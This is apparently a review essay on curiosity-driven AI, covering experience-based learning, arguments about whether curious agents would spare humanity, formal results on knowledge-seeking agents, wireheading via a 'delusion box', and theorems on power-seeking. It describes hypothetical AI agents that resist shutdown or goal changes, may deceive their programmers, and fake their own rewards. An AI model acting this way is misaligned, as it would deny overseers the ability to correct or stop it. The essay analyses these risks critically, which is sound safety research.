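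Both men have founded companies on these ideas. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London (Kahn, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, 2026). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, in which Huang and Lin explain why their firm, Sequoia, invested, describes a "superlearner" that would have no pre-training and would discover all knowledge through its own experience, starting with elementary motor skills. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. By September it had added six cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026).

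In July Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company, and founded Oak Lab in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's approach as learning from experience instead of from large data sets. The lab aims to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, which The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* compares to the power of a human brain. Investors take the data-limit argument seriously enough to fund the lab, but their funding doesn't show that a superlearner would work.

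### What models trained on human text have discovered

Two mathematical proofs released in late 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that language models can't discover anything and can only pass on what people already know. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. On 20 November, four months after Sutton's conference talk, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, relayed the opinion of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, that the proof of the conjecture uses a completely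 new construction.

Silver and Sutton's joint position from 2025 holds up better than Sutton's from 2026. They said that progress driven *solely* by imitating human data was slowing, and they counted DeepSeek's reasoning model, which learned problem-solving strategies through reinforcement learning, as an example of learning from experience. Today's leading models also start from human text and then practise on problems with checkable answers. A proof checker supplies what Silver and Sutton mean by a grounded reward. The new proofs are therefore evidence against discarding human data, as Ineffable Intelligence plans to do, and may well be evidence for adding experience to it, though it is hard to say how much each contributed.

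Mathematics is also an easy test for a model that learns only from text, because whether a conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis is true follows from axioms that are already in textbooks. To answer an empirical question, such as whether there are cups in the study, someone has to go and look. The thought experiment about spirits and Newton concerns empirical knowledge, so the proofs barely weaken it.

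They also show little about whether a capable system would choose its own questions. Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859, and Levent Alpöge guided the approach to it until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### Investigating without curiosity

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even a machine that needs to explore wouldn't need to be curious. Their case appears in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity.

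People who expect a superintelligence to be curious often argue that without an interest in new things it would miss facts it needs, so it would have to acquire that interest. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a false dilemma. Human curiosity includes an impulse to investigate, pleasure in finding things out, and approval of curiosity itself, even in other animals such as raccoons. They argue that only the investigating helps an agent achieve its goals, and that an agent can decide when to investigate by estimating the value of information.

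One of their examples is a patch of odd-looking dirt that might hide treasure. Suppose the chance of treasure is 5%, the treasure is worth 100, and digging costs 2. On average the agent gains

$$0.05 \times 100 - 2 = 3$$

so an agent with no interest in dirt digs. At a chance of 2% the expected gain is zero, and below that it walks past.

A second agent has the same values plus a curiosity bonus of 1 for every new hole. It digs whenever the chance of treasure is above 1%, because the expected treasure and the bonus together then cover the cost. The two agents behave differently only at patches where the chance is between 1% and 2%. There the curious agent loses up to 1 per hole on average, counting only treasure and digging costs.

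Calculation can also make the investigation more efficient. If the agent can use a perfectly reliable metal detector at a cost of 0.5, it should scan first and dig only if the detector beeps. Its expected gain is then $0.05 \times (100 - 2) - 0.5 = 4.4$. Scanning raises the expected gain by 1.4, even though it turns up no treasure itself, because it saves the agent from digging 95 useless holes in every hundred.

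The 5% figure is the obvious difficulty, because curiosity seems valuable precisely when nobody can estimate the benefit of finding out. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that human instincts about what deserves a look already contain such estimates, because evolution kept the instincts that were useful. People investigate a squawking noise in the bathroom but don't check each morning that their hands are still attached. A machine could study past cases in which idle curiosity turned out to be useful, learn what kinds of information tend to help for non-obvious reasons, and adopt a rule. It might investigate every mysterious squawk, but odd patches of dirt only when digging is easy. It could also improve on human curiosity, since people find Thor's anger more gripping than the mathematics of lightning.

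This argument is convincing for a machine that already knows a lot, but less so for a beginner. A robot that starts out believing that odd patches never hide anything will never dig, so it will never collect the cases that would correct its belief. Someone has to supply a record of earlier digging, a starting belief that unfamiliar patches might hide something, or a bonus that gets the robot digging before it has evidence that digging is useful. A superintelligence that has read human history already has such a record, but a newly built robot may have only what its designers put in.

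Yudkowsky and Soares then ask whether an agent without curiosity would add it later. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It can predict that it would be glad afterwards if it changed itself to pursue happiness, but it declines because the change would lead to fewer cubes. They apply the same reasoning to curiosity. An agent that already investigates whatever is worth investigating has no reason to make itself enjoy investigating, just as a driver has no reason to want a drug that makes opening car doors delightful and might lead the driver to open and close the door all day without getting in.

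By the same reasoning, an agent could stop exploring once it had learned enough. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent that values only tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying different recipes, then switch the remaining galaxies to the best one and never try another. It would know that people found this boring, but it wouldn't care. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to want cheesecake, but the example shows how an agent can explore on a huge scale without any lasting attachment to novelty.

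Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with the more efficient calculation. This fits poorly with the titanium cubes. An agent that wants discoveries for their own sake can predict that it will make fewer useless ones without the drive, which it would count as a loss. The replacement makes sense only if the agent sees its curiosity as a crude means to something else. They allow for this in a note that limits the pressure towards efficiency to agents that don't prefer to pursue information in an emotional way.

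In another note, which matters more for robots with intrinsic rewards, they write that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires connected with the value of information. They doubt that these would look like human curiosity. Their argument is therefore mostly about agents that nobody trained to be curious. They explain why curiosity need not appear on its own, but their reasons don't rule it out in agents that engineers train to have it.

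### Building the drive in

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of "brain-like AGI", thinks engineers will probably build in a curiosity drive. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns from scratch, as he thinks much of the brain does, guided by built-in rewards. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, first published in 2022 and last revised in January 2026, he writes that an innate curiosity drive "may be necessary" for such a system to become powerful. He also calls it dangerous, since an AI could satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people care about much more. For example, an AI curious enough about patterns in the digits of π might wipe out humanity and cover the Earth with supercomputers that calculate more digits.

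Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares less than it first seems, because he is describing what a learner may need to become a superintelligence, whereas they are describing what a mature one would do. He too expects curiosity to become a handicap eventually, and he thinks programmers could then improve the AI's performance by switching curiosity off. He therefore considers it a milder problem than the parts of alignment for which nobody has a plan.

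The π example is more worrying under some reward formulas than others. If an agent is rewarded for surprise and its predictor can't calculate π, each new digit looks like a random choice among ten and yields $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, for as long as the computers run. This is the noisy-TV problem again. An agent rewarded for learning progress would get nothing from the digits if its predictions never improved. It might get a burst of reward on discovering that a short program generates every digit, but would then have little reason to keep printing them. With information gain, as with the die, the result would depend on what the designer had included in $z$. A better formula can therefore remove the fixation on π, but not the competition Byrnes describes, because any subject that still yields reward can take up land, energy and computers that people need.

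The plan to switch curiosity off depends on timing. If programmers do this too early, the AI may stop improving before it can work out for itself what is worth investigating. If they wait too long, it may be capable enough to resist. Byrnes lists "prevent my goals from changing" among the instrumental goals that many different motivations would produce. Programmers might have to find the right moment by trial and error, with systems that could be trying to deceive them, and he says he has no great answer to this problem. In his account, the AI's plans also depend on a learned estimate of what is good, which the built-in reward has shaped over a long period. Turning off the reward for curiosity would stop it from shaping that estimate further, but what the AI had already learned would remain until more training changed it.

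The weakest part of Byrnes's case is the premise that a capable learner needs a curiosity drive. He says only that it *may*, and he is writing about brain-like AI, not language models, which he thinks can't really figure things out beyond what people already know. The proofs of autumn 2026 make that view of language models hard to maintain for mathematics. If systems that start from human text can get so far on questions people give them, developers have an alternative to building a curious learner from scratch. Human text is less able to replace curiosity in a robot that has to learn about a particular house, so Byrnes's premise looks stronger there.

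### Whether a curious AI would keep people around

Byrnes treats a curious AI as a competitor for resources, whereas Elon Musk hoped it would protect humanity. When he introduced his company xAI in July 2023, Musk said that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would be pro-humanity, because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this approach to programming morality into an AI, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use, and called it "the best thing I can come up with" for AI safety.

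The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander quoted and answered these remarks in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He liked the spirit of the plan and thought that understanding the universe was an admirable goal for an AI, but not enough by itself to ensure safety. One of his objections was that many scientists are fascinated by fruit flies, but the flies seldom benefit from it.

Musk's argument needs several steps that he didn't supply. An AI that found people interesting would have to want them alive, not just want to know about them. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations that use few resources. It would also have to want people to be well, since an AI that experimented on people might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. *maximal curiousity is not useful*,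 another reply to Musk, adds that people find conflict more interesting than harmony, judging by their fiction. An AI with similar tastes might leave poverty in place to see how it affects people.

The interest would also have to last. Alexander points out that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats, learned what happened, and gone back to drowning rats to see how long they struggle. An AI rewarded for learning progress could lose interest too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns 100 units of reward from its first year of studying people, and that each later year earns half as much as the year before. It can never earn more than 200 units. In the eighth year it earns less than 1, so any other use of the same land and energy that yields 1 unit a year would be better.

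The best reply on Musk's behalf is that people keep making new inventions, languages and quarrels, so there may always be more to learn from them. Extinction is also permanent, so an agent that isn't sure what it will want to know in a thousand years has a reason not to destroy a source of information it couldn't replace. This value-of-information argument is reasonable, but it justifies less than Musk wants, because a zoo, a frozen archive or a few isolated villages might preserve most of the information. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about xAI in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, arguing that happy, healthy, free humans are not a very efficient way to produce truths.

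Schmidhuber, who invented the learning-progress reward, has made both hopeful and gloomy predictions about AIs' interest in humans. In *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), an interview with the Indian newspaper The Hindu, he gave artificial curiosity as the reason for both claims in the headline. A year later, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Juergen Schmidhuber*, he said that AIs would at first be fascinated by life and the history of civilisation, but would lose interest once they understood them and then find other AIs the most interesting sources of information.

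He didn't take this to mean that they would kill people. In *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the consulting firm BCG, he compared humans to ants. People are smarter than ants and not very interested in them, but they don't set out to exterminate them, and there are still a great many ants. His hope differs from Musk's because it relies on the AI being interested in other things. But people still kill ants when they build where ants live. Whether an indifferent AI would be harmless depends on whether it needed the same space and materials as people, and a curious AI would have a use for both.

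Schmidhuber did not offer curiosity as a guarantee either. In the interview with The Hindu, he compared teaching values to an AI with raising children. Parents let children explore but punish them for burning ants with a lens, and he said that nobody can prove they will turn out well. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he wrote that attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly "seem doomed", because many users will give their AIs many different goals. He still sees curiosity as a route to capability. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, a technical note from September, Schmidhuber (2026) includes it in his survey of methods for AI that improves itself, and adds that full self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

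Alexander's other main objection is that developers couldn't reliably produce the curiosity Musk had in mind. If they rewarded an AI whenever it seemed curious, it might uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to Neptune's moons, but it may have learned to want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty. Or it may care about existing things but not possible ones, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate the picture. If it had learned to value complexity in the information-theoretic sense, it might replace people with random noise. Alexander admits that these cases are exaggerated, but the last is essentially the noisy TV problem on a larger scale, and simulated agents have already shown that weakness.

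Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then tell it to be curious, and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people, whereas an AI built to be curious above all would have no reason to listen. This is a good reason to make curiosity an instruction that can be withdrawn rather than the foundation of an AI's goals. It only helps if the AI would actually stop, and Alexander thought in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to install any goal, including obedience, with reasonable certainty.

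## What theorems say about curious and control-seeking agents

A theorem's premises are explicit, which makes it easier to see where it stops applying. The formal results relevant to curious machines fall into four groups, which cover agents that want only knowledge, reward-seeking agents that explore very thoroughly, agents whose ordinary goals make power useful to them, and an ideal agent that might seek power for its own sake.

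Except for those on ordinary goals, the results in this section build on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives each one a starting weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simpler environments start with more weight. After each observation, it updates the weights using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to work out what an agent would do if computing power were no obstacle.

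### Agents that want only knowledge

In 2011 Laurent Orseau, a French computer scientist, replaced AIXI's reward with the goal of gaining knowledge. The agent in his *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* needs no teacher to set it tasks. It looks for observations that it considers unlikely. This works well in a world without randomness, because an unlikely observation always rules out many candidate worlds. In a world with randomness, the agent has the same weakness as a robot rewarded for surprise. Orseau acknowledged in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

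Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the design by rewarding the agent for gaining information about which world it is in. They proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI generally can't do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, explain that a reward-seeking agent like AIXI learns how good its own policy is, but not necessarily what would have happened if it had acted differently.

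The proof relies on there being only a finite amount to learn. Suppose the cup robot knows that it is in one of 1,024 equally likely houses. Finding out which one takes $\log_2 1024 = 10$ bits, so on average it can't gain more than 10 bits however long it explores. If it could always find a plan expected to yield at least 0.01 bits, it would follow that plan or a better one, and after a thousand rounds there would be nothing left to gain. The information it can expect from any plan must therefore shrink towards zero. By then, any plan would lead to the same results in all the houses that the robot still considers possible. The real house is among them, so the robot's predictions are right.

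A trap offers nothing to learn, so a knowledge-seeking agent assigns it no value. Orseau contrasts this with an agent whose only goal is to predict correctly. That agent might jump into a trap where every observation is the same, because its predictions there would be perfect. But a knowledge-seeking agent can avoid a trap only if it has some reason to expect one. A robot that has never seen stairs, for example, may move toward the top step because it expects to learn a lot there.

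Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built approximate versions of these agents and put them in small mazes with a dispenser that gave rewards at random. When the agents knew the layout and only had to find the dispenser, the ones that sought unlikely observations stayed beside it, because its rewards were the only thing they couldn't predict. The agent that sought information gain had nothing left to learn and wandered. When the agents also had to learn the layout, the information-gain agent explored much more of the maze than the others. In one run it found the dispenser early, moved on, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

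The guarantees hold only if the real world is one of the environments the agent considers possible, and they describe long-run behaviour. Leike and Hutter showed that a program can approach the behaviour of a nearly optimal knowledge-seeker, with answers that improve the longer it runs, but nobody can tell when an answer is good enough. The theorems also don't cover what the agent does to its surroundings while it learns, such as taking apart a dishwasher to gain information about it.

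### The delusion box

An agent that can control its own sensors might prefer to fool itself. In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The cup robot would have a crude version if it could hang a photograph of a full dishwasher in front of its camera. Ring and Orseau compared four ideal agents, then asked what would change if the world could also alter an agent's code.

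| What the agent seeks | What it does with the box | What changes if the world can alter its code |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sets its reward to the maximum | It acts like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact |
| A goal defined by its observations | Shows itself the observations that meet the goal | It finds somewhere safe to use the box, or pursues the goal in the world |
| Correct predictions | Feeds itself a predictable stream | It must accept some wrong predictions in order to watch for danger |
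| Knowledge | Doesn't use it consistently | It protects its code but goes on investigating |

Suppose a reward-seeking agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, and expects to average 0.5 if the box exists but goes unused. If $p$ is the agent's probability that the box exists, trying to use it is worth more than $p$. Leaving it alone is worth less than $0.5p + (1 - p)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum reward in every world without a box. Trying to use the box is therefore better when $p$ exceeds 2/3, and may also be better at lower values.

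The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from the box because it writes the box's program and already knows what will come out. Orseau told MIRI that an agent can manipulate its environment to fake rewards but not knowledge. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial aim that can't be faked this way.

Another way to avoid the problem may be to calculate how well the agent is doing from its learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations, as *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends. A robot that counted clean cups in its model would not raise its count because of the photograph. This needs an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent without one has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

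Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker covers an idealised version that already knows its environment, and it uses the early design, which can get stuck observing noise. Orseau later accepted that watching static on a detuned television might also count as self-delusion.

They concluded that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as designed. That is a good reason to prefer it for a machine meant to keep studying the real world, but it is weak evidence that the machine would be safe. An agent that uses a delusion box needs the outside world mainly to keep itself and the box running, whereas a knowledge-seeker has a use for all of that world. It also has a reason to stop people from altering its code.

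### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction or incapacity

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, considered agents that seek an ordinary reward but explore enough to be sure of finding the best policy eventually. An agent with policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$, with probability 1,

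$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened before time $t$. $V^\pi_\nu$ is the agent's expected discounted reward from then on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same position. This seems a modest requirement, because past mistakes don't count against the agent. A robot that has fallen down the stairs and broken still meets it if nothing the robot could do would increase its expected reward.

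The theorem also needs what they call the No Heaven assumption, that in the real environment the agent's expected reward never approaches the maximum of 1. The agent may get the maximum reward now and then, but no course of action gives it nearly maximal reward for good. Under that assumption, for any event whatever, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The agent's own destruction is one such event. The proof goes roughly like this:

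1. Choose any computable course of action, such as driving off the top stair, and a situation in which the agent could take it that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent takes it five times and never again.
2. Imagine another world that is identical until the sixth attempt and pays the maximum reward forever afterwards. A computer could simulate this world, so the agent has to be asymptotically optimal there too.
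3. Since the agent never makes the sixth attempt, both worlds look the same to it, and its expected reward stays below 1. In the imagined world it could have had 1 at any time by driving off the stair once more. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the premise.
4. The same reasoning works for any finite number of attempts, so the agent must try everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up.
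5. If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1 - \varepsilon)^n$, which falls to zero. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, it is 37% after a hundred attempts and 0.004% after a thousand.

The agent survives only if its destruction becomes "inaccessible", meaning that no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some plan of fixed length would have at least an $\varepsilon$ chance of causing it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that a person or an autopilot that can no longer do anything destructive has lost much of its ability to act, though they don't mean this to apply to a chess program, which could never destroy itself anyway.

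They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time. The theorem covers some agents whose exploration is a form of curiosity, including BayesExp and Inq, which seek information gain as the knowledge-seeker does. Both explore less as there is less to learn, but they never stop completely.

The theorem also applies to damage the agent does to its surroundings. If the family has a valuable vase, an agent of this kind will eventually break it, unless something such as a fall down the stairs first leaves the agent unable to.

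"Sooner or later" could be a very long time, though. Suppose the robot tries the stairs at the end of years 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. With a 1% risk per attempt, it has a 96% chance of getting through a ten-year working life. The theorem still implies that it would be destroyed or incapacitated if it ran forever, but that may not matter to an owner who only needs it for ten years.

### Whether prior knowledge escapes the theorem

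Step 2 requires that the agent can't rule out the imagined world. Cohen and colleagues say that their results apply to agents that can't exclude any computable environment in advance. If a robot's designers have told it that falling downstairs never leads to a very high reward, it doesn't have to keep checking whether it does.

People seem to rely on knowledge of this sort. One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never settle the question, and it bothered him that he might be missing out.

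An agent doesn't even need to exclude the possibility, as long as it thinks it sufficiently unlikely and weighs the costs. The paper's example has two actions, which are easiest to picture as levers. The left one always pays 0.5. The right one pays nothing until some unknown moment and then pays 1 forever. At the start the agent thinks there is a one-in-two chance that the right lever will never pay and a one-in-four chance that it pays already. With a discount of 0.9, trying it once and going back to the left lever if it fails is worth

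$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 \approx 0.59$$

which is better than the 0.5 from never trying. But if the right lever fails at step 100, the chance that it will ever pay has dropped to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent gives up. If the lever starts paying at step 101, the agent will never know.

AIXI reasons this way and may stop exploring altogether, which Cohen and colleagues call reasonable given their theorem. Strong prior knowledge can therefore exempt an agent from the theorem, but the agent then loses the guarantee of optimality and is only as safe as its beliefs are accurate. A robot that has learned from human text probably knows that stairs are dangerous but won't know which shelf in a particular house is loose. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor.

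### Power as a means to ordinary goals

An agent can seek more options even if it isn't curious. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. They describe this as seeking power, by which they mean being in a position from which an agent could do well under many different reward functions.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, explain the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. Give these three outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0 in every possible order:

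| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Survival is the best outcome for Pac-Man in four of the six possible rankings of death, the cherry and the apple. For any set of values that makes death best, swapping death's value with the cherry's or with the apple's gives a different set each time, and both make survival best. So at least twice as many sets of values favour survival as favour death.

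Turner and Tadepalli extended this to agents that don't maximise anything. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings in this way changes which outcome it brings about. Suppose there are $n$ different changes, each of which turns every setting that leads to death into one that leads to survival, and no two changes ever produce the same setting. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that goes left whatever its settings, because that agent isn't retargetable.

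Their analysis of another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, connects this result with exploration. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, couldn't find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it collect treasure it had never discovered elsewhere. A better explorer might be able to reach both a key in the first room and a sword in another. If the key is worth more, it can stay in the first room, but swapping the two values makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect better learning algorithms to be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power, partly because they explore better. On this view, a curiosity bonus could make power-seeking more likely just by helping the agent discover ways to gain power, even if it gave the agent no desire for power.

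"Most" in the theorem means most rearrangements of values, but engineers don't choose rewards by rearranging values at random. Someone who writes a reward for a household robot presumably doesn't want the robot to resist being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli say they haven't proved that people will build agents that seek power over the world.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the theory. They assume that an agent learns some goal, and they consider all the goals that fit its behaviour in training. These goals can differ over situations the agent hasn't encountered. For example, an agent in the game CoinRun learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

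Suppose the cup robot is in an unfamiliar building, where it can either shut down for good or go to rooms it can visit repeatedly, including a storeroom. One goal compatible with its training gives shutdown a value of 10 and the storeroom a value of 4 per visit. If all future visits to the storeroom count as two visits after discounting, the storeroom is worth 8 in total and the robot shuts down. Swapping the two values makes the storeroom worth 20 in total and shutdown worth 4, so the robot stays on. The swap changes nothing about the familiar places, so the new goal fits the training equally well.

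If $n$ rooms allow such an exchange, each goal that leads the robot to choose shutdown has $n$ counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown. The robot therefore avoids shutdown under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals, or 90% for nine rooms. It can collect the storeroom's reward repeatedly, but the reward for shutdown only once.

Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions, the most doubtful of which is that training picks a goal at random from those compatible with it. They also assume that no reward is negative, although a robot penalized for every minute of activity might choose to shut down. The number of states is finite, the agent gives substantial weight to later rewards, and it can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. The shutdown state must also be new. If developers regularly rewarded the robot for shutting down during training,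 the theorem would not apply, but they would still have to test whether the robot had learned to shut down.

### Power for its own sake

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideal agent would also seek power directly, out of curiosity, even when power didn't immediately increase its reward. They say the same concern applies to an AI scientist that pursues truth purely out of curiosity.

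Their starting point is Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that predicts its own future actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Let $\zeta$ be its current policy and $\pi^*$ the optimal one. They add a term for the gap between the two policies, and then show that the same gap appears in the formula for variational empowerment, an estimate of empowerment that a learning agent can calculate:

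$$\text{estimated empowerment} = \text{true empowerment} - \mathbb{E}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i)$$

The sum runs over the steps the agent looks ahead. As the agent learns, its policy approaches the optimal one, the divergence falls to zero, and the estimate rises to the true value. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that universal AI maximises empowerment.

The equation doesn't seem to support such a strong conclusion. On the open grid used earlier to explain empowerment, a robot has 2.58 bits of empowerment over two steps in a corner and 3.70 in the middle. If the robot in the corner starts with an estimate of 2 bits, learning can raise the estimate to 2.58 bits while the robot stays there. To send the robot to the middle, its objective would have to reward the true empowerment of different positions, but the term that Hayashi and Takahashi add contains only the divergence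 between policies.

Their rule for choosing actions, which subtracts $\lambda \ln(\pi^*/\zeta)$ from an action's score, also has a problem. If $\lambda$ is positive, as they state, the rule lowers the scores of actions that the optimal policy takes more often than the agent does, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. $\lambda$ is negative in one place in their appendix, which would correct the direction. With either sign, the rule relies on the optimal policy, which the agent hasn't found yet.

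The paper includes no experiments, and its derivation assumes unlimited computing power and an agent whose candidate worlds include the real one. Its informal example is more convincing than the derivation. In the example, two regions offer the same short-term reward, but one gives the agent more control. An agent that cares only about reward might be indifferent between them, whereas an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more control. That preference follows from the definition of an agent built to seek empowerment, so the example doesn't establish that every ideal agent shares it.

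### Needing power and wanting it

Power, like curiosity, can be an instrumental or a terminal goal, and we can again tell which by making it useless for any task. If the cup robot's owner offers to lock three rooms that will never contain cups again, a robot that wanted access only to find cups has no reason to object, but a robot rewarded for empowerment does, because it would lose options. Designers could try to change the first robot's behaviour by changing its task, for instance by rewarding it for shutting down. For the second, they would have to remove the reward for empowerment or outweigh it.

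None of these results gives a probability that a real robot will resist shutdown or wreck itself. The theorems about knowledge-seekers and doomed explorers describe agents that consider every computable world and run forever. They give no dates, and any real robot will consider far fewer possibilities. Hayashi and Takahashi's derivation concerns an agent with unlimited computing power. Turner and Tadepalli count reward functions, so deriving a probability from their theorem requires knowing how likely engineering and training are to produce each one. Krakovna and Kramar fill that gap by assuming that all compatible goals are equally likely. Their 90% figure for a nine-room building is a probability only if that assumption is right, and they ask for further research on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

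## Experiments with curious agents in simulated worlds

The theorems don't show how an ordinary learning program behaves when curiosity is its only motivation. Researchers have mostly studied this in video games, which they can run millions of times and which keep a score that the agent doesn't need to see.

### Playing without a score

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) implements the idea of rewarding surprise only in things the agent can influence. Its curiosity module measures prediction error in a compressed description of the screen that leaves out anything the agent can't influence.

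The curiosity module's first test was in a nine-room maze from the game *Doom*, where the only task reward was +1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away by the shortest route, a standard learner never found the vest, while the same learner with the module found it every time. An agent with an information-gain bonus found it 46% of the time on average, but it used a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonuses. From 350 steps away, the learner with the module still found the vest in about two-thirds of runs.

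"Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction" also tested agents with no task reward. In *Doom*, the agent learned to walk along corridors and often crossed the whole map. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it received no task reward for either. It got stuck at a pit 38% of the way through the level, because jumping the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. Falling in ended the agent's reward, so it got no learning signal that there was more to explore past the pit.

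*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* extended the experiment to 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game score only to measure the results. Agents that used the same kind of description as Pathak and colleagues' agent outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games. A curious agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.* reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and beat bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that the emulator reached its limit and began flashing random background colours.

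Outscoring a random player is a low bar, and in a few games, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random. The study suggests that curiosity does well because game designers lead players through new sights and challenges, so an agent looking for novelty tends to collect points too. The scores therefore reflect the design of the games as well as the agents' curiosity. The cup robot's house isn't designed this way, so looking for novelty wouldn't necessarily lead the robot to the dishwasher.

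*Montezuma's Revenge*, the game whose first room defeated DQN, was a harder test because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* reports that with no score at all, one agent with the novelty bonus found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level. These are the average results when agents received the score as well:

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with the score only | 2,497 |
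| Agent with the score and a prediction-error bonus | 400 |
| Agent with the score and random network distillation | 8,152 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

The agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms, a form of the noisy-TV problem. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the door.

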